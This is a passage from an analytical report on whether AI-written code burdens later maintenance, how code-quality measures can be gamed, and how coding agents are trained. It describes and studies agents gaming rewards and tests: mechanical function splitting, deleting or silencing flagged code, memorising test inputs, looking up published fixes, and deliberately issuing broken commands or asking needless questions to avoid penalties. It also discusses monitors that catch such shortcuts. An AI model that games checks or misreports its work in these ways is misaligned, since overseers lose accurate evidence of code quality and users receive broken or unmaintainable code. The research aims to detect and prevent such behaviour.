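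The losses in this study are probably larger than a well-run team would see. About two-thirds of the pairs started with failing tests, but the agents never saw those tests and so couldn't know what they had broken. Developers normally add a change's tests to the repository, where the next agent can run them. In 28% of the cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change for the previous task, and the experiment went on to the next task anyway. A real team would usually notice the missing feature before asking for the next one.

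### Why the comparisons disagree

CodeThread's rewritten functions also had to pass the existing tests, yet agents still scored about 5 points lower when they built on them, with a rough interval of 3.5 to 6.7 points if every run is treated as independent. SWE-Maintain found no such loss for code that passed, but its gain of 2.7 points applies to the stricter standard. For the new task alone, it estimates a loss of 1.1 points, with an interval from a loss of 3.8 to a gain of 1.6. That narrows the conflict between the studies, but some disagreement remains because the two intervals barely overlap and CodeThread also required existing tests to keep passing.

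Part of the difference between the CodeThread and SWE-Maintain results may come from how much the second task depends on the first. In CodeThread, the agent always has to work on the functions that it or the original developer wrote. In SWE-Maintain, only 122 of the 200 later tasks changed a file that an earlier developer patch had also changed, and 55 didn't depend on the earlier changes. If agent code caused a 5-point loss in those 122 tasks and none in the others, the average loss would be about 3 points. SWE-Maintain's result for the new task alone can't rule out a loss of that size.

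Behaviour that no test covers probably matters too, and SWE-Maintain includes an example. In the parse-crontab project, an agent had to make the code work with Python 3. The developers had defined replacements for the outdated names once for the whole file, but the agent fixed only the places that the task used. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. At the third task, other code relied on the missing names, and 8 of 10 tests failed for a reason unrelated to the new work. CodeThread found the same kind of hidden problem, but SWE-Maintain's analysis counts this case as healthy. CodeThread may reveal more of these cases because it replaces whole functions, while a typical developer patch in SWE-Maintain changed only 17 lines outside the tests.

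Project size could also contribute. The median repository in SWE-Maintain has 1,744 lines of Python, so an agent can read all of it before making a change. In a large codebase, the agent has to guess which other parts depend on a function. CodeThread's results are consistent with this. The average loss was 6.7 points on SWE-Bench Pro, where a fix touches about five files, and 3.8 points on SWE-Bench Verified, where it usually touches one. But the benchmarks differ in many other ways, and neither team varied project size while keeping everything else the same.

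Both studies ran each version of a task only once. An agent that solves a task half the time will get different results in half of all pairs of runs, even from identical code, so many of CodeThread's 454 split outcomes must be due to chance. But chance should favour each side about equally, so it doesn't explain a split of 292 to 162. In SWE-Maintain, the first change in each sequence serves as a check on chance, because both runs started from the same code. Their success rates differed by 1.8 points, in the opposite direction from the later loss. Single runs therefore make the smaller comparisons unreliable, but they don't explain the overall losses in either study.

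Selection is the most serious problem for the conclusion that passing code carries no debt, because the cases where agents' code passed the earlier tests were easier. When agents started from the developers' code, they met the stricter standard in 54.3% of these cases, compared with 23.7% of the cases where their own code had failed. Selection doesn't bias the comparison within the easier cases, since both versions use the same tasks, but it leaves out the harder ones.

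How Pan and colleagues divided the cases can also hide the harm they were looking for. Suppose an agent's first change works but has an awkward structure, which leads the agent to break something in the second. The third task then starts with a failing test, so Pan and colleagues would attribute the trouble to an inherited failure, although awkward code caused it. CodeThread avoids this problem because it has only two steps and checks the tests before the second begins. But it has a selection problem, because only about half of the tasks met its conditions for GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5. Some of the discarded versions had already resolved the issue, so keeping them would have given the agent's code an advantage.

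Together, the two studies are good evidence that broken behaviour is the biggest problem agents pass on to later agents. To a lesser extent, behaviour that the tests don't cover probably also causes problems, especially when the next change involves the same functions. Neither study provides much evidence that the length or complexity of agents' code makes it hard for other agents to work with. Longer sequences of tasks in large repositories, with several runs of each, would be a better test, because an effect too small to detect after one change could add up over fifty.

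### When people make the next change

In the studies of line survival, people made most of the later changes to agents' code, so it matters whether people find that code harder to work with. Patel and colleagues left people out of their comparison because they couldn't recruit enough developers. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence, from an experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers.

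In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second phase, the researchers randomly assigned each new participant one of the resulting programs to extend without AI. Because these participants had not written the code, the time they needed was a fairly direct measure of how easy it was to understand and change.

The second group took about as long to extend the AI-assisted code as the other code, with no significant difference in completion time or in the quality of their code. Borg and colleagues measured quality with CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that falls when a file contains patterns known to make code harder to follow. CodeScene sells tools based on this score and employs the lead researcher, but completion time doesn't depend on the score. The researchers also registered their plan in advance, which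 made it harder to pick a convenient result afterwards.

The code may have differed in how easy it was to change, even though the study found no significant difference. If the 151 participants had divided evenly between the phases and groups, each group would have had about 38 in each phase. With groups of that size, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.64 standard deviations. Programmers vary a lot in speed, and if the standard deviation were half the average time, the study could reliably detect only slowdowns of about a third or more. It would probably have missed a slowdown of 10%, which would matter a great deal to a company.

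Random assignment also applied only to the second phase, so Borg and colleagues treat their first-phase results as observational, including a median time saving of 30.7% with AI. The developers who used AI well may have differed from the others in ways that affected their code. The researchers' statistical model suggested better code quality when the original developer habitually used AI, but the effect was small and uncertain.

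The experiment took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common. Participants used assistants that completed code or answered questions in a chat, so they probably read more of the AI's code than developers who hand whole tasks to an agent do. The finding is therefore reassuring about AI that assists a programmer, but it provides little evidence about code that an agent wrote mostly alone.

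The experiment by Borg and colleagues also couldn't test what happens when developers return to their own projects, because everyone in the second phase was new to the code. Normally the person who wrote a piece of code can change it faster than a stranger, because they remember how it works. If an agent wrote it for them, they may not have that advantage, even if the code is just as clear. The researchers call this risk cognitive debt.

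## Which measures hold up when someone optimises against them

Most of the code studied so far came from people and agents who weren't trying to score well on the measures researchers later applied to it. A better score may no longer mean better code when a company ties bonuses to low churn, or when an AI developer rewards a model for avoiding static-analysis warnings. Researchers have already tried such rewards. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) describes one that includes warnings from Pylint, a static-analysis tool for Python, some of them about style and complexity.

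### How a target breaks a measure

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, and all of them apply to code.

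- **Regressional.** A measure equals the goal plus some noise, so choosing the best score also selects for luck. Suppose a company compares 20 coding agents and keeps the one with the fewest reverted changes. If half of the variation between agents is luck, about half of the winner's apparent advantage will disappear the next quarter, although nobody cheated.
- **Extremal.** A relationship that holds in the usual range can fail outside it. Shorter functions tend to be easier to read, but a program made only of two-line functions forces the reader to jump between hundreds of them. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), this failure is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply at the extreme.
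- **Causal.** Someone moves the measure by a route that doesn't affect the goal. Well-designed code may need fewer edits, but a manager who forbids edits to merged code would lengthen the life of every line and improve none of them.
- **Adversarial.** The people or models being measured have goals of their own. In a famous and possibly untrue story, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras. A developer who earns a bonus for each bug fixed has a similar reason to be careless first.

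A developer who games a target has limited time and colleagues who may notice, whereas a model in training makes a very large number of attempts, and training makes whatever scored well more likely to recur. A single attempt that happens to find a shortcut can be enough to start this process, even if the model never planned to deceive anyone. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) left adversarial effects out of its analysis because models at the time weren't capable enough to manipulate a measure. It warned that later models might be, and coding agents now manipulate measures regularly.

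El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, where pushing a measure too far is useless, from a strong form, where it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on how common very large gaps between the measure and the goal are. Such gaps are easy to create in programming, because a program can pass every known test and do nothing else.

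### Splitting a function to lower the erosion score

The erosion score from SlopCodeBench is easy to game. It is the share of a program's complexity in functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 10. Suppose the invoice software has one function with a complexity of 24 and 100 lines. Its mass is its complexity times the square root of its line count, or 24 × √100 = 240. The other functions are simple and have a total mass of 160, so erosion is 240 / 400 = 0.60.

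An agent optimising for a lower score splits the function into three functions of 36 lines each, and each one calls the next.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclomatic complexity | 24 | 9, 9 and 8 |
| Decision points | 23 | 8 + 8 + 7 = 23 |
| Lines | 100 | 108 |
| Mass of this code | 240 | 54 + 54 + 48 = 156 |
| Mass above the cutoff | 240 | 0 |
| Erosion | 240 / 400 = 0.60 | 0 / 316 = 0 |

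All 23 decisions are still there, and the eight extra lines only pass data between functions. A developer who wants to add a payment method has to follow the same logic as before, now spread over three functions.

Good programmers also split long functions, which helps when each piece does one job that a reader can understand separately. The score depends only on branches and lines, so a mechanical split can score the same as a helpful one. The cutoff also lets trivial edits improve the score. If an agent moves one decision out of a function with a complexity of 11, none of that function's mass counts as eroded any more.

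### What agents did when they had a score to improve

Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg (2026) tested something close to this example in *From Cosmetic to Structural*. They asked an agent running a small open model to make 24,620 programming-contest solutions easier to maintain. The agent, which never saw the tests, worked on every file twice, once using only its own judgement and once with a tool from Borg's employer, CodeScene, that reported the file's CodeHealth score and listed its faults.

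With the tool, the agent raised the score in 70% to 82% of runs, depending on the programming language, compared with 31% to 47% without it. In Java, the tool also raised the share of the agent's edits that moved code into new functions from 6% to 45%, and renaming variables became much less common. Most of the oversized functions disappeared. But the new functions had to exchange data, so the number of Java functions with too many inputs rose from 1,080 to 4,825. Without the tool, the agent also added such functions, but fewer than half as many.

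The refactored programs failed their tests more often when the agent had the tool, by 2.3 percentage points in C++, 3.7 in Python and 8.6 in Java. According to the published rates, in 13% of Java runs without the tool and 27% with it, the agent raised the program's score but the program then failed its tests. The C++ figures are almost the same. A reward based only on the score would have counted all of these runs as successes.

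The tool was still useful, as the share of runs that both raised the score and passed the tests rose by 21 to 26 percentage points. The agent had not been trained to maximise the score. In two of the seven sessions that Hagatulah and colleagues read, it stopped because it judged the last fault to be inherent in the algorithm. Training on the score would discourage it from stopping in such cases.

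Other experiments found similar side effects. In *Automated Extract Method Refactoring with Open-Source LLMs* (2025), Llama 3.2 reached the lowest complexity of any model, but many of its programs failed their tests, possibly because it had left out some of the logic. Orlanski and colleagues used a list of wasteful patterns to lower GPT 5.5's erosion, but the list also reduced the number of checkpoints where the model passed all tests from 29 to 18. Two other models lost three checkpoints or fewer, so part of that drop may be chance.

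Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson (2026), in *REFINE*, gave GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 lists of warnings for 450 Java files from 15 projects. The models removed between 68% and 73% of the warnings, but a separate maintainability index changed by about 2% or less, and the researchers found no case where a model had removed duplicated code. Some warnings probably disappeared because the models deleted the code that triggered them. In 146 of the 1,350 outputs, the model had deleted public methods, which other parts of the project may call. Waseem and colleagues used static checks and did not run the projects' tests, so it is unclear how many files still worked.

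The best evidence on tests comes from *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026). Agents wrote 30 programs, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel, and could run tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests combined the same features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test did both in one query.

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often far fewer of the hidden ones. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. One agent asked to write a compiler instead produced a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

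Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which goes too far. The combined tests are harder, and even a careful programmer who builds features one at a time can make honest mistakes in how they work together. Hidden tests of single features would help distinguish memorised answers from poor integration. Whatever the cause, anyone who looked only at the visible tests would have badly overestimated these programs.

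### The cheapest way to fake each measure

In the table, "noise" means variation unrelated to code quality. "Tested" means researchers observed this kind of exploit, or a close equivalent, when agents worked towards the measure. "Reasoned" means the exploit follows from how the measure works.

| Measure | Cheapest way to improve it without improving the code | Delay | Noise | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
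| Churn | Push only finished drafts, or postpone fixes to day 15 | Two weeks | High, because it depends on how often people push | Reasoned |
| Line survival | Add new code around a faulty line instead of correcting it | Months | High, because one huge pull request can reverse the result | Reasoned |
| Duplication | Reword the copy so that its lines no longer match | None | Low for exact copies | Reasoned |
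| Complexity | Split functions mechanically, or leave out logic | None | Low | Tested |
| Warnings | Silence the tool with a comment, or delete the flagged code | None | Moderate, because some flagged problems aren't real | Deletion partly tested, silencing reasoned |
| Reverts | Patch a bad change with another commit instead of undoing it | Days to months | High, because reverts are rare | Reasoned |
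| Test pass rate | Write code that handles only the test inputs | Minutes | Low if the tests are reliable | Tested |
| CVE counts | Remove the AI tool's signature from commits | Months to years | Very high, because most flaws are hidden or untraceable | Reasoned |
| Success on later tasks | Guess the tasks and prepare for them | Hours on a benchmark, months in a real project | High for a single task, because the same agent can pass once and fail once | Reasoned |

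Silencing a warning takes almost no effort. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) explains that SonarQube ignores every warning on a line of Java that contains the comment `//NOSONAR`. An annotation on a whole class can also silence warnings about code added later. CodeCureAgent, a tool that repairs warnings automatically, uses such comments only for their intended purpose, on warnings it classifies as false alarms. But the warning count falls by the same amount if an agent silences a warning about a real fault.

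Line survival is almost as easy to fake. Suppose an agent has to make `parse_date` handle British dates. It adds a second function that calls `parse_date` and swaps the day and the month, instead of correcting the original. All the old lines survive, but the next developer has to understand two functions.

A measure can have low noise and still not be useful. For example, a complexity score is perfectly repeatable, but it barely helped Patel and colleagues predict which code would make the next task fail.

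### What makes a measure hard to fake

Suppose it takes 16 hours to structure the invoice software's upload feature so that any likely change is easy, and 2 hours to add a crude shortcut that prepares for only one particular change. If the author knows which change the company will use as a test, faking good structure with the shortcut is the obvious choice.

Now suppose the company picks one of 20 possible changes at random and doesn't announce it. The author would need 40 hours to prepare shortcuts for all 20. In 16 hours, the author could prepare shortcuts for eight and would pass only 40% of the time. Doing the work properly is then the quickest reliable way to pass.

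A measure is therefore most resistant when it meets four conditions:

1. The outcome lies in the future, so the author has to commit to a design before anyone knows what changes it will need.
2. Someone else chooses the test, so the author can't pick an easy one.
3. The author can't see the test in advance, so a shortcut for one case is a gamble.
4. Faking a good result costs at least as much as doing the work, which requires a wide range of possible tests.

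A measure that meets only one of the first three conditions can still be easy to game. Line survival is measured after the code is written, but an author can fake it by adding an extra function. GitClear set the rule that a duplicate block needs five matching lines, but an author who knows the rule can reword every fifth line. Hidden tests are harder to game, and in SpecBench they exposed differences that the visible tests had missed. But if they check only a few predictable inputs, an author can guess those inputs.

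Hiding tests also becomes less effective during training. Even if a model never reads the hidden tests, it gains a little information about them from every reward, and after enough attempts at the same tasks it can fit them almost as closely as visible ones. A developer with a quarterly target learns in the same way, but more slowly. The tests therefore have to keep changing for hiding them to remain effective.

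Success on later tasks can meet all four conditions if the tasks are new and varied. But the agents studied by Patel et al. and Pan et al. had no incentive to make later tasks succeed, so the case that this measure holds up under optimisation still rests on reasoning. One possible weakness is that an agent expecting unknown requests could add options to cover them all, which would leave more code to maintain.

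### Watching how an agent passes the tests

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen team, 2026) uses three properties to compare ways of rewarding coding agents. These are scalability, or whether a signal is practical to produce at the volume training needs; faithfulness, or how much of what the user wants it captures; and robustness, or whether it stays accurate while a model optimises against it. The team, which builds AI models at the Chinese company Alibaba, argues that most existing methods have only two of these properties. Tests are scalable and fairly robust but capture only a small part of what users want. AI judges are scalable and more faithful, but models learn to exploit them. Expert reviewers are faithful and robust, but there aren't enough of them.

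The team's own results suggest that calling tests robust is too generous. When the team trained a model on real programming tasks and rewarded it for passing tests, the model learned shortcuts such as looking up the published fix. The team then added a monitor that checked the log of the model's actions, including its commands and internet use, and reduced the reward for suspicious behaviour. AI agents acting as reviewers searched for new shortcuts during training and added them to the monitor's list.

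| Average over three benchmarks | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests without a flagged shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests with a flagged shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The last row is the sum of the other two. The model trained without the monitor has a raw pass rate almost 8 points higher, although it solved far fewer tasks honestly.

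The 0.56% figure is probably too low, because the same monitor that penalised shortcuts also counted them. A model trained to avoid the penalties could have learned shortcuts that the monitor misses, which would be counted as honest successes. An independent check of the successful attempts would show how many there were. The 20-point rise in unflagged successes is still too large to dismiss, because undetected cheating would have to be very common to explain all of it.

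Monitoring makes faking harder without changing the tests, since the agent now has to pass them and also leave a convincing record of honest work. The team found a similar advantage in judging web pages by using them. When an AI judge scored pages from screenshots and source code, models learned to write longer and longer code to get higher scores. Code length stayed stable when the judge clicked buttons and filled in forms in a real browser, because extra lines don't make a broken button work.

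The Qwen team concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as models improve, and that developers have to keep updating their checks. The experiments support this for the tests and judges the team used, but they don't show that every measure loses its effectiveness equally fast.

A monitor of this kind detects cheating to get a passing result, but not poor design. The agent that copied `parse_date` didn't look up answers or change tests, so the monitor would not have flagged it.

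### The price of resistance

A computer can calculate complexity, duplication and warnings for a pull request in seconds, at almost no cost. Measuring success on later tasks takes many more attempts, because a single result depends heavily on chance. In the experiment by Patel and colleagues, the outcome differed between human and agent code in about 18% of comparisons. At that rate, a study would need roughly 570 tasks, each attempted once from each version, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference at the usual significance level. At $1.51 per attempt, the average for GPT 5.5 on a SlopCodeBench checkpoint, the 1,140 attempts would cost about $1,700.

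That is affordable for comparing two models. But the result would be an average over hundreds of pieces of code, so a team could learn almost nothing from it about whether a particular pull request was good. To judge a single change, the team would have to try many different later tasks on it, several times each. Using human developers would cost far more.

Real future changes can also take months to arrive, as in the date-parsing example. Researchers avoid the wait by replaying changes from a project's past, as Patel and colleagues did, but the original solutions are often public, so a model may have seen them in training or may look them up. In the Qwen team's training data, the agent retrieved existing solutions in 4.3% of attempts. It passed the tests in 72% of those attempts, compared with 60% of all attempts.

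Newly written tasks avoid both the wait and the leak, but they take work to produce. Orlanski and colleagues wrote the 36 problems in SlopCodeBench by hand, had another member of the team review each one, and discarded problems that agents could solve in one attempt. A lab that trains on such problems would have to keep replacing them.

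## Using delayed outcomes to train coding agents

AI developers improve coding agents largely through reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that earned a reward more likely. The model attempts a programming task several times in separate copies of a repository, and tests score each attempt, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If 4 of 16 attempts pass, the average score is 0.25, so each passing attempt is 0.75 above average and each failing one is 0.25 below. Training then makes the steps in the passing attempts slightly more likely and those in the failing attempts slightly less likely. If all 16 pass, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from the task. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 50 papers on such training. It recommends using tests as the main reward wherever the code can run, and judging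 qualities such as readability only in code that passes.

Tests can discourage some lasting damage. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes a recipe that trains a model on 1,700 tasks and gives an attempt a score of zero if it breaks existing behaviour, however many new requirements it meets. This penalty targets the broken behaviour that Pan and colleagues found to be the main burden agents leave for later work, but it doesn't help with damage that no test detects.

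The reward for a change arrives within minutes or hours, but the maintenance problems it causes can take months to appear. In the invented example, the agent that copied `parse_date` would have received full reward on day 0, and the first evidence that the copy was a problem came on day 290. By then the agent's developer would probably have replaced the model. The record could still help train a successor, but reinforcement learning works best on attempts by the model being trained. It would also be unclear how much of the problem to attribute to the agent, since a reviewer had approved the copy and another developer had later fixed only the original.

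### Signals from users within hours

Cursor trains its own coding model, Composer, on how people respond to it in everyday use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from users' sessions, turns their reactions into rewards, updates the model, checks it on benchmarks and releases it. Because the cycle is short, nearly all the data come from the current model. At that pace, a fault that appeared after 290 days would concern a model nearly 1,400 versions old.

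In a comparison on live users, Cursor's training increased the rate at which the agent's edits persisted in the codebase by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Cursor doesn't give the original rates or define how long an edit had to persist. Users typically respond within an hour of an edit, so the signal probably reflects whether they accepted the work more than its long-term quality.

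The model also found two ways to game the reward:

- **Broken commands.** Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, such as a malformed request to read a file. The model learned to issue one deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken commands as failures.
- **Unnecessary questions.** Part of the reward depended on the model's edits, so it learned to avoid risky ones by asking the user to clarify the request. The share of responses that contained edits fell steeply until Cursor changed the reward.

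Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a benchmark, and that each exploit works as a bug report. This is convincing for broken commands and needless questions, which people notice immediately, but much less so for code like the copied date function, which satisfied everyone who saw it until October.

A slightly later signal is whether the agent's code is still there when the team merges the pull request. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this survival for users of the open-source agent OpenHands. They divided conversations into about 152,000 units of work, each running from a user's request to the agent's finished response. Only 4% had a survival score, partly because they left a unit unlabelled if they couldn't tell which commits it had produced.

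To use the other 96%, the team had a language model label every unit for 24 features, such as skipped tests or a frustrated user. They then trained a smaller model, called a critic, to predict both the features and survival. Given one success and one failure, the best critic scored the success higher 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A critic trained only on benchmark tasks did so 45% of the time. Success on those tasks therefore poorly predicted which code people would keep, even over this short period.

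Wang and colleagues also trained a coding model on 3,673 units in which all the code survived until the merge. The model solved 50.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 46.6% before training and 46.2% when trained instead on a random selection of the same size. The gain over the original model is 19 tasks out of 500, which may partly be luck. The benchmark tests only whether a fix works, so the result doesn't show that the model's code became easier to maintain.

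### Ranking the solutions that pass

If two attempts pass the same tests, ordinary training rewards them equally, even if one calls `parse_date` and the other copies it. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, describe a method called Gagar that separates them. Xiaomi used it to train its MiMo-V2.6 models. It has three steps:

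1. The model attempts each task 16 times, and the training program keeps tasks where some attempts passed and others failed.
2. A second AI agent inspects the repository and all the attempts, runs its own checks where necessary, and ranks the attempts that passed.
3. The training program shifts credit from the lower-ranked passing attempts to the higher-ranked ones. The total credit for passing stays the same, as do the penalties for failing.

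Suppose 4 of 8 attempts pass, each normally earning a credit of 0.5, and the grader gives them weights of 1, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.2. Gagar multiplies each credit by its weight, then scales the four results up so that they again total 2. The credits become 0.68, 0.61, 0.58 and 0.14, and even the worst passing attempt earns more than a failure.

The grader scores five weighted qualities: a suitable approach (30%), precise implementation (25%), a small change (20%), no unwanted side effects (15%) and consistency with the codebase (10%). Consistency includes reusing existing code, so a good grader could have marked down the copied date function on day 0.

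At step 28 of training, the model trained with Gagar solved 62.2% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, while the model trained on tests alone solved 50.2%. The tests-only model had reached 58.5% at step 20 before its performance collapsed, so about two-thirds of the 12-point gap comes from the collapse. Avoiding that collapse is a benefit of Gagar, but it has more to do with stable training than with maintainable code.

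On a sample of 30 tasks, Claude Opus 5 rated the quality of the Gagar model's solutions at 4.03 out of 5, compared with 3.70 for the other model. Opus was not the grader used in training, but it applied the same five criteria, so the ratings show that the Gagar model learned to write code that scores well on those criteria. Dong and colleagues didn't test whether anyone found the code easier to change later.

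One of the criteria could even harm the codebase in the long run. The grader marks down refactoring that the task didn't require. This makes pull requests easier to review, but an agent that always makes the smallest possible change will rarely reduce technical debt.

### Rewards from static analysis

Static analysis is much cheaper than an AI grader. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, combined it with tests in a method called REAL:

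reward = α × quality + (1 − α) × share of tests passed.

Quality is 1 if the tool finds no problems and 0 otherwise, and α sets the balance between the two parts. Code that doesn't run gets −1. For maintainability, the tool was MyPy, which checks Python code for problems such as missing or mismatched type labels. A type label states, for example, that a function takes text and returns a date.

In early experiments, the researchers rewarded quality alone, and the model learned to produce empty programs or programs made only of comments. An empty program has no faults for a tool to find, so it received the maximum reward. The researchers then trained models of three sizes with each reward. The table shows how the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, performed on a set of programming problems.

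| Reward used in training | Passes all tests | No MyPy problems | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| Tests only | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| Quality only | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| Both (REAL) | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

A quality-only reward did little damage to this model's ability to solve the problems, but it severely reduced the smallest model's. After training, the smallest model passed the tests on 4.4% of problems, down from 19.7%, even though 99.8% of its programs had no MyPy issues.

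On 85 database tasks, rewarding models only for passing tests raised the largest model's pass rate from 64.7% to 87.1%, but the share of its programs without a detected security flaw fell from 88.2% to 5.9%. The two smaller models showed the same pattern. The detector tends to flag too much, so some of the flagged programs may have been safe, but the fall is large enough to suggest that training on tests can make untested qualities much worse.

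Yao and colleagues used the same kind of detector to train and judge the REAL models, so their quality figures have the same weakness as Gagar's. Type annotations help the next developer a little, but MyPy would have accepted the copied date function.

### Which methods improved independent measures

*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of techniques for improving AI-written code. Only 70 measured any aspect of quality other than the one the technique was meant to improve. Kadam then tested ten techniques, giving each the same number of model calls for generating code. The simplest, best-of-*n*, generates several solutions, discards any that fail the task's example tests, and keeps the one with the fewest serious warnings.

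The table shows results for the open model Gemma 4 31B. The two columns on the right are independent of the warnings that the techniques tried to reduce. Cognitive complexity is averaged per function, and the 1-to-5 rating comes from Claude Opus 5.5.

| Technique | Warnings per 1,000 lines | Cognitive complexity | Maintainability rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 26.5 | 9.8 | 3.74 |
| Best of four | 19.2 | 8.9 | 4.48 |
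| Repeated fixing of warnings | 10.2 | 9.0 | 3.94 |
| Reinforcement learning, then best of four | 12.9 | 8.4 | 4.51 |

In the main test, best-of-four raised the maintainability rating for all four models by 0.31 to 0.74 points and clearly reduced complexity for two of them. Having a second AI role review the code also raised the rating for all four models, but it rarely beat best-of-four when both used the same number of calls.

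Repeatedly fixing warnings removed the most warnings but received lower ratings than best-of-four on every model. Reinforcement learning with a reward modelled on REAL also cut warnings sharply on the two models Kadam trained. It was clearly better than best-of-four in only one comparison on the independent measures, where one model's rating was 0.17 points higher. Ratings by two people showed no clear difference between best-of-four and any other technique.

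These results suggest that generating several solutions and choosing carefully among them can provide much of the benefit claimed for quality training, without the training. Best-of-*n* also has a drawback: on both Gemma models, it passed fewer hidden tests as the number of samples grew. The independent measures are still proxies. A reader's opinion of a short program is better evidence than the warning count a model was trained to lower, but it doesn't measure how long the next change took.

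Kadam also found that more capable models wrote cleaner code by default. Across thirteen models, the share of new programming-contest problems a model solved correlated at −0.96 with its rate of maintainability warnings. Three much weaker models strengthen this correlation, but general gains in capability may still have reduced warnings more than any technique aimed at code quality.

### Scoring a change by the tasks that follow

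The most direct reward for maintainable code would be success on later tasks. After an agent finished a change, the training program would give the resulting code to a second agent along with several new tasks, and reward the original change according to how many the second agent completed. This would measure later outcomes in hours instead of months.

There appears to be no published example of training coding agents with a reward for early changes that make later ones easier. *WEAVE* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes close: it turns the histories of real pull requests into sets of interdependent tasks and trains agents with a reward for partial progress through each set. But that reward measures how much of the connected work an agent has completed, not whether its early changes made later ones easier. The benchmarks by Pan and colleagues and by Orlanski and colleagues could supply suitable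 tasks, but both teams used them only for measurement.

Such training would be expensive, but not prohibitively so. Suppose a developer used the 1,700 tasks from *Cross-Benchmark Transfer*, with 16 attempts at each, and tested every attempt on eight later tasks. This would take about 218,000 extra runs and cost about $330,000 at SlopCodeBench's $1.51 per attempt.

Noise is a more serious obstacle. If an agent solves about half of the later tasks, chance alone would typically move a score based on eight tasks by about 18 percentage points. Patel and colleagues found an average difference of about 5 points between building on human code and building on agent code. Training can average out noise over many attempts, but it needs a great many attempts when the signal is this weak.

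A very strong agent might succeed at the later tasks on almost any code, so training wouldn't penalize badly structured changes. If the model in training did the later tasks itself, it might learn to write code that it can follow easily but that people can't. Using several different models for these tasks, and occasionally people, would reduce both risks.

### Predicting the long run from the short run

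Economists face a similar delay when they evaluate job-training programmes, whose effects on employment can take a decade to appear. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang, 2019) proposes combining several early results to predict the late one. For a Californian programme, this method could have estimated the effect on employment over nine years from the first year and a half of data.

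For code, a company would start with old pull requests for which it knows both the early signs and the eventual cost. Suppose it finds that

predicted repair hours in the first year = 2 + 6 × *c* + 0.5 × *d*,

where *c* is 1 if someone corrected the change within 30 days and 0 otherwise, and *d* is the number of duplicated blocks it added. The company then compares two agents after one month.

| | Corrected within 30 days | Duplicated blocks per change | Predicted hours per change |
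|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 10% | 1.2 | 2 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 3.2 |
| Agent B | 5% | 0.6 | 2 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 2.6 |

Agent B should save 0.6 hours per change, and the company has learned this eleven months early.

The estimate depends on two main assumptions. The choice of agent must affect the long-run hours of work only through the early signs in the formula, and the relationship between those signs and the hours must be the same as in the old data. Both may be roughly true when a company compares two agents that were never trained on the formula, but they fail once the predicted hours are used as a training reward. Agent B could learn to reword every copied block, which would lower its predicted hours to 2.3 without lowering the actual hours. The formula is therefore safer for choosing between a few finished models than for training one.

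Early signs that predict later outcomes may also be hard to find. Complexity and erosion scores barely predicted success on the next task, and Orlanski and colleagues found this for all nine versions of the erosion score they tried.

Training on predicted outcomes has worked over much shorter delays. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a model on unfinished attempts, using an AI judge's score in place of the test result. When two attempts at a task had different results, the judge's scores agreed with the tests only about 60–65% of the time. Yet the model solved 51.6% of new tasks, compared with 49.7% for one trained on complete attempts and real tests, and its training used about half as many tokens. A rough predictor can be good enough to train on. But the researchers built the judge's criteria by comparing past attempts with existing test results. To do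 the same for maintenance, a developer would first have to collect months of outcomes, and the models would have changed in the meantime.

### Today's repositories as training data

Delayed outcomes also affect models more slowly through pretraining, the stage before reinforcement learning in which a model learns from huge collections of text and code. These collections include public repositories, so future models will learn partly from code that earlier models wrote.

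The best-known evidence of harm comes from *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov and colleagues, 2024). They trained a series of small language models, each on text produced by the one before. The text became less accurate and less varied with each generation, and rare content disappeared first. In code, unusual but valuable solutions might similarly disappear, while common habits such as copying functions might spread.

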